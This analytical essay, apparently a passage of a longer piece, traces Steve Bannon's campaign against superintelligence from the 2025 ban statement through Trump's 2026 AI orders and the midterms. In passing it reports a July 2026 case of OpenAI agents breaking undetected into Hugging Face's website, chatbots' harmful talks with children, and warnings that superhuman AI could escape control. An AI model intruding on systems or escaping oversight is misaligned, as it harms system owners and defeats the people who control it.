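Bannon was one of hundreds of initial signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern AI, and Stuart Russell, another leading researcher. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the Pope's AI adviser, Paolo Benanti. Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Homo Deus* Bannon had recommended in 2021 as a guide to what the elites were planning, also signed. Musk, whom Bannon had promised in January to take down, was an early supporter of the institute.

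Bannon gave no public reason for signing at the time. The announcement quotes eleven signatories, but not him. Dastin's Reuters article, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, reported that neither Bannon nor Beck had immediately answered a request for comment. The interview with Becker nineteen days earlier is the closest thing to an explanation.

The institute released a poll of American adults with the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the results and discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher. Asked about "superhuman AI", 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% said that developers should go ahead only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controlled. The institute added these together to report that 64% opposed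 development until scientists agreed it was safe. The poll also found that 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said, based on the 5% figure, that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people who did not support unregulated development may have been unsure or may have wanted a regulated race.

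A direct poll question about superhuman AI also can't show how much people care about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The foundation had reason to hope for the opposite result, which makes the finding more believable. It suggests that Bannon's warning about jobs was more likely to win votes than his warning about human survival.

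### What Bannon signed

Bannon committed himself to much less than a ban on AI by signing the statement. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and it welcomed controllable tools for health, energy and education in its announcement. A chatbot that does the work of a junior accountant falls well short of that definition, so the prohibition would not directly help the under-30s he had spoken of in May. AGI, which he complained about to Becker, might not meet the definition either. The statement has no clause on monopolies, visas or brain implants.

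A prohibition that can end also fits poorly with his religious argument. If the makers of AI are mocking God, a scientific consensus that their product is safe would not make the project less blasphemous. But under the statement's wording, the prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, and it does not have to be lifted once they do. Someone who wants a permanent ban can therefore sign honestly, as can someone who wants superintelligence as soon as it is safe.

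The demand for "broad scientific consensus" is the strangest part of the statement for Bannon to support, because he had attacked rule by experts and called transhumanism the religion of a technocratic elite. He was now asking that elite's scientists to certify the technology. This conflicts with his earlier views less than it seems to, because scientists can prolong the prohibition by disagreeing but can't end it without public consent. The requirement for public consent is populist and matches Bannon's view that the American people, not the "tech bros", should decide. He would face a harder test if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public believed them.

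### Objections to the statement

Russell denied that the statement was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say has a significant chance of causing human extinction. But Tegmark said in the same announcement that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Tegmark's description fits the text better, since the statement calls for an outright prohibition on development and includes no tests that a company could pass.

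Tegmark came closer to Russell's view in a debate hosted by Shapira with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who opposes a ban. Tegmark argued that superintelligence would in effect be a new species, more capable than people in every way and potentially far more destructive than hydrogen bombs. He said its makers should therefore have to prove to a regulator that it is safe, as drug companies do. The comparison works well for the burden of proof but less well for the method. Drug regulators let a company develop a drug and test it on volunteers before they decide, whereas the statement would forbid the development that would produce such evidence. Bengio answers that scientists must first work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Much of the disagreement is about whether they can do so without building anything close to superintelligence,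 which is an open question.

Other critics reject the premise. Roger McNamee, a technology investor hostile to the big companies, told Woolf that a language model only applies statistics to old data and so can't threaten human existence, except by putting everyone out of work and causing a revolution. He thought companies had started talking about doom because it made their products look revolutionary. His claim about motive is plausible, but his argument about statistics is weak, because a system's danger depends on what it can do, not on how simply its workings can be described.

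The statement names no government or agency to enforce the prohibition. It also doesn't mention China, an odd omission for Bannon to accept, since he called himself a "super hawk" on that country. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that the same institute had asked for a six-month halt in AI training in March 2023, and that Silicon Valley had ignored the request.

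A US prohibition would need the administration's support, but Trump's advisers had already taken the other side. Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, had recently dismissed existential risk. The week before the launch, David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" for warning about the technology.

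## The dispute with Trump over AI, November 2025 to December 2026

After signing the Statement on Superintelligence, Bannon spent a year trying to change Trump's AI policy without breaking with Trump. In December 2025 he told Axios that fast and lightly regulated AI would unite left and right against the president. He was warning Trump that the technology companies would drive away the voters who had elected him, an argument that could persuade even a president who cared nothing about superintelligence.

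### The order against state AI laws

The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. The moratorium's supporters tried again to pass it that autumn, through the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it thought too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

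Bannon dismissed the order as unenforceable. He was right that a president can't cancel a state law by decree, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. But a state legislature may still decide not to pass a law if it expects the order to lead to a federal lawsuit and a smaller broadband grant.

### What Bannon asked for

In a January 2026 interview, *Build the AI Wall*, Bannon asked the government to break up Big Tech, force AI labs to be transparent, and leave the states free to regulate. He had wanted to break up Big Tech since at least 2018 and had fought federal preemption the previous summer. The demand for transparency was newer, and it was the only one of the three about how companies develop AI.

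The transparency Bannon wanted also depended on defeating preemption. Congress had not required it, but in September 2025 California had enacted a law making the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If Trump's lawyers succeeded in overturning laws like California's, Bannon would lose the closest thing to what he wanted.

None of these measures would stop a company from building superintelligence, which Bannon had asked governments to prohibit three months earlier. A company could publish everything it did and still build it, and if regulators broke the company up, each part could continue the work. In May, Bannon and more than sixty other Trump allies signed a letter asking Trump to have AI systems vetted before release. This came closer to a prohibition, but it would not cover a system that a company built and kept for its own use.

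The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the superintelligence statement of October 2025, issued a broader programme, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, in March 2026 after a meeting in New Orleans. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), it contains 33 principles, including that humans must remain in charge of AI and that people should keep their agency and liberty. The declaration also opposes concentrations of power and calls for holding companies accountable. It suited Bannon better than the October statement, which had no clause on monopoly, his longest-standing complaint.

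### The Washington conference

The institute organised a one-day conference in Washington, the Pro-Human Assembly, on 15 September 2026. Its timing was lucky. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had together broken into the website of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone noticing at the time. The weekend before the conference, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay that cited the break-in and AI's growing ability to improve itself. He promised to rein in development of the most advanced systems and asked for regulation to make developers more transparent and encourage outside audits. His rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it.

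Trump replied on Monday in a series of social media posts. He called the existential fears "a hoax" and rejected new federal rules because AI mattered to the economy and to the country's lead over China, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026). When Bannon spoke the next day, he was contradicting the president.

Bannon spoke directly after Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. Sanders had said that an AI more intelligent than humans would escape human control, with potentially catastrophic consequences, and had called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". Bannon praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk", then added that they had "a quite different opinion" of the president and were trying to rise above partisanship.

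In October 2025 Bannon had complained about companies pursuing AGI with no controls, but he explained the danger in terms of enhanced humans and eternal life. By praising Sanders's description, he now endorsed an account in which the machine itself gets out of control, though his own phrase for the danger, a "bottomless pit abyss", did not explain how this would happen. This was the closest he had come to the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares had brought to War Room a year earlier.

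Both men also attacked the companies' owners. Sanders said a handful of the richest people in the world had made virtually all the decisions about AI. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

Sanders welcomed the new pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, although he thought them far from enough. Bannon accused the chief executives of exploiting a crisis. He said they wanted the public to carry the risk, "including potential bailouts when they come", while they kept the profits. He had made almost the same charge to the Harvard Salient early in 2025. The charge was still a prediction, and it doesn't explain why a company hoping for public money would ask for outside audits. A company might want regulation for selfish reasons, for instance because smaller competitors would struggle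 to comply, but Bannon's accusation was about bailouts.

The rest of the programme focused less on superintelligence. Two parents whose children had killed themselves described the harmful conversations the children had with chatbots beforehand, and the actress Ashley Judd spoke about bias against women. The economist Daron Acemoglu also attended. A coalition this wide can agree that AI needs stronger safeguards, but Curi noted that the speakers didn't necessarily agree on which ones.

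### A law or an order from the president

Sanders said that he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would introduce a bill the following week to ban the development of superintelligence. Bannon preferred that Trump act by himself, arguing that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" because the technology, its opportunities and its dangers were all complicated.

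He was right about the delay. The House was due to leave Washington two days after the conference and not return until after the November elections. Its leaders expected to spend the short session that followed on the Pentagon's budget. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said that Congress would "potentially" need to impose guardrails but that writing a bill that could pass would take some time.

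An executive order takes much less time than a law, but the president has to want to sign it, and the day before, Trump had rejected the reason for signing one. His refusal was an obstacle for Sanders as well, since a bill needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. But Sanders can collect votes and wait for another president, while Bannon has to change Trump's mind to get an order.

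Orders are also easy to undo. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. Trump cancelled that order on the day he returned to office. Biden had also used the act only to require reports, and a president who tried to forbid private research would probably need a new law from Congress. The prohibition that Bannon had signed on to may therefore require the legislation he wanted to avoid.

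Bannon's approach makes more sense for measures that Trump could support for his own reasons. At the conference, Bannon said that the United States should first "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, and then regulate AI at home. The Commerce Department already controls exports of advanced chips, so a president could tighten the rules without a vote in Congress. Wanting America to stay ahead, as Trump plainly did, would be reason enough to do so, even for a president who did not believe that AI might escape human control.

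Even on chip sales to China, the two men disagreed in practice. In December 2025 Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Bannon demanded that China get "no chips" at all, legal or smuggled. His best hope of presidential action therefore still required Trump to reverse his own decision.

### The China objection

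On the day of the conference, Johnson warned lawmakers against going too far, saying that Congress could not halt AI development because "we will lose the race". This is a serious objection to a national ban. If American companies stop and Chinese companies don't, the danger remains, and the ban changes only who, if anyone, controls the technology.

Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping under which both countries would pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology, with "no free ride" and no stealing, so that it could not catch up while the United States wrote its rules. This plan was more specific than his position in early 2025, when he had proposed only some kind of regulation.

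Restricting chip exports answers Johnson only in part. A shortage of chips would slow Chinese laboratories and give Washington time to regulate. But DeepSeek had already matched an OpenAI model on a limited computing budget, and export rules can't stop Chinese engineers from reading published research or designing their own chips. If the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, a Chinese one would be just as deadly if it arrived several years late. At some point the United States would have to resume work, accept the Chinese system or negotiate.

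A treaty would deal with that danger directly, but each government would need a way to verify the other's compliance, and Trump would have to want the talks. Bannon's hostility to the Chinese Communist Party makes it hard for him to accept such a treaty. The export controls could in principle serve as pressure for an agreement, but Bannon didn't propose that in the remarks Curi reports.

Johnson's argument also has a weakness, because it assumes the race is worth winning. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves itself without limits. If he is right, the first country to build such AI would lose along with the others. Opponents of a moratorium have to show that this outcome is unlikely, or that the leading country could stop in time.

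### Conviction or political positioning

There is a good case that Bannon, a campaign strategist, was behaving like one. In October 2025 he had already identified the power of the technology companies as a coming political issue. His warning to Axios two months later was about Trump's coalition. Attacking billionaires also let him explain the failures of Trump's administration without blaming Trump, as he had done with Musk. When he had to choose, he put the party first. In October 2026, a month after Trump had called the fears a hoax, Bannon argued for a Republican victory in the midterms and declared "we can't afford to lose", as CBS News' *Steve Bannon on the GOP and the midterms* (2026) reported. If he had thought uncontrolled AI was the most urgent danger, he might have hesitated to campaign for a party whose leader denied it.

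That choice has an innocent explanation. Bannon thought only the president could act quickly, and he would have had no influence over Trump if he had helped the Democrats. He also had other reasons to want a Republican Congress, starting with immigration.

Two facts support the view that Bannon's opposition to AI is sincere. War Room was attacking the merger of people and machines in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics. Bannon also talks about human survival, which came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of public worries. A strategist who simply followed public opinion would have chosen jobs and children's safety instead.

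Bannon also took some risk by contradicting the president within a day, beside a socialist senator who had just insulted him. The conservative Washington Examiner mockingly called the event a "Sanders-Bannon AI love-in" and sent Crilly (2026) to ask activists from both camps about it for *What did a progressive and a MAGA warrior make of Bernie and Bannon?*

But the dispute seems to have done Bannon little harm. Latchem (2026), in *Steve Bannon Stunned by Trump's MAGA Disaster Among Men*, still described him in November as one of the president's most influential supporters. For nearly two years he had criticised the companies, the visas and the executive order but not Trump himself, which probably protected him. He most likely believed his warning about AI and also saw an advantage in it. His loyalty to Trump limited what he did about AI more than any doubt about the danger did.

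### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, two weeks after the conference, Trump met leading technology executives at the White House and signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI in official documents and communications. The executives signed a separate accord the same day, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

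The new name confuses the debate that Bannon joined. In the statement he signed in 2025, "superintelligence" meant only AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under Trump's order, the word covers any AI, including the kind the White House was inviting children to explore in a competition. A voter who hears that Bannon or Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could now reasonably think they want to ban chatbots. Legislators can avoid this confusion by defining the term in a bill, which campaigners can't do in a slogan.

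Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" on 6 December, even after the order, and although Trump had called people who refused the new term "the enemy". On 4 December Trump had defended the name as more accurate, then added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. The remark was more a joke than a policy, but it was quite different from calling the fears a hoax.

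The accord is a little more encouraging for Bannon, since it shows that Trump would deal with the companies directly. But it is a weak form of the presidential action Bannon had asked for, because without a law it lasts only as long as Trump and the executives wish to keep it. Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, wanted Congress to write it into law. He argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026), published two days after the midterm elections, that this was the way for the party to win back the issue of AI safety by 2028.

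### After the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November by wide margins. Latchem describes Bannon on election night as speechless at exit polls that showed Trump's support among men collapsing. Left and right had shared a platform in September, as Bannon predicted, but there is little sign that AI turned voters against Trump's party. Spicer's article lends some support to the view that the result proved Bannon's warning from the previous December right. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that groups campaigning for AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

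Bannon told The New York Times, "We're having a civil war inside the Republican Party," according to Raw Story's *'Strap in': Trump's longtime ally predicts all-out GOP war after midterm wipeout* (29 November 2026). He meant a fight over the future of Trump's movement as a whole.

The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Transformer judged that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature. Bannon had wanted to avoid Congress because it was slow, but the election helped Sanders's route through Congress more than it helped his own. Bannon's influence with Trump may now be most useful in persuading the president to sign an AI bill passed by a Democratic Congress.
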